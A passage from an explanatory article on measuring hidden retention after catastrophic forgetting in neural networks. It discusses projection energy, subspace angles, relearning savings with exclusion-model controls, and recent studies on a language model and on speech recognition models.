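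PE(K) = ‖U Uᵀ H‖² / ‖H‖²,

where the columns of U are the K old directions and H contains the final activations. If K random directions replaced the old ones in a layer of 512 features, the expected share would be K/512.

| Number of directions K | Projection energy | Expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.165 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.327 | 0.195 |
| 200 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
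| 300 | 0.583 | 0.586 |

The share has to rise as K grows, whatever the network kept, but Trivedi and Melwani take the steady rise as a sign that the network spreads old information over many directions. The overlap exceeds that of random directions most for the first few directions, and the excess is gone by 300. The measure also ignores labels, so it can't show which directions separate the old classes.

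The average angle between the old and new subspaces was 79°. The paper doesn't say how many directions it compared, but two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space are about 80° apart, so the final features may be largely unrelated to the old ones. The probe's 46.8% could come from old information in new directions, as the paper proposes, or from features the network learned from the nine later tasks. The study didn't include an exclusion model, which would help distinguish these explanations.

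### Relearning speed

Psychologists have long used faster relearning as a sign of memory that a person can't otherwise express. They call the effort saved "savings". For a network, researchers can count the training steps or labelled examples it needs to reach a chosen accuracy on the old task:

savings = 1 − (effort to relearn) / (effort to learn without having learned it before).

The result depends heavily on the network in the denominator. The numbers below are invented.

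| Training history | Steps to reach 80% on task 1 | Savings of the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1,000 | 90% |
| Tasks 2 to 10 only | 110 | 9% |
| Tasks 1 to 10 (full network) | 100 | |

Compared with a network with random weights, the full network seems to retain almost everything about task 1. But an exclusion model, which never trained on task 1, learns it nearly as fast by using general features from the other tasks. Only the remaining 9% could be due to training on task 1.

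In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), networks that practised a growing list of tasks needed less and less retraining on the old ones. From the third task onwards, they also learned new tasks more easily, so part of the reduction in retraining may have come from better general features.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made a much closer comparison using invented facts and the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. One version of the model learned a fact. A control version saw the same names and answers but never the link between them, and a third version learned a wrong answer. All three then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. From a checkpoint 100 steps into this stream, Zhou retrained copies on one old fact at a time and measured how quickly the log-odds of the right answer among eight candidates rose.

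During the first 16 updates, the measured rise was on average 0.177 larger for facts the model had learned before, which corresponds to about 19% higher odds. The advantage appeared with all three random seeds. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage over the control, so practice with the question doesn't explain the result. In a rougher comparison, facts the model had learned before needed about 18% fewer updates than facts it had never seen in any form.

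But the model had only partly forgotten these facts. Before retraining, their log-odds were still about 0.4 higher than the control's. The advantage in retraining remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, but the only procedure that nearly removed the difference also badly damaged the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that savings survive complete forgetting.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) brought speech recognition models closer to complete forgetting by training each one on one language and then switching it to another, such as from German to French. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German with the original decoder dropped to 25.9%, almost the same as when the decoder received shuffled audio (25.4%). Yet the models relearned their first language 14% faster than models without that early exposure.

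The advantage held even against models that had started with a related language, such as English before French, so general features of related languages can't explain all of it. Linear probes for German speech sounds ranked the models in the same order. In the early layers, models that started with German did best, followed by those that started with English and then those trained only on French.

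Plantinga and colleagues then replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never been trained on the first language. The swap removed the relearning advantage entirely, according to the abstract, or a significant fraction of it, according to the introduction. Either result is evidence that relearning used what those layers had kept, which the probe scores alone couldn't establish.
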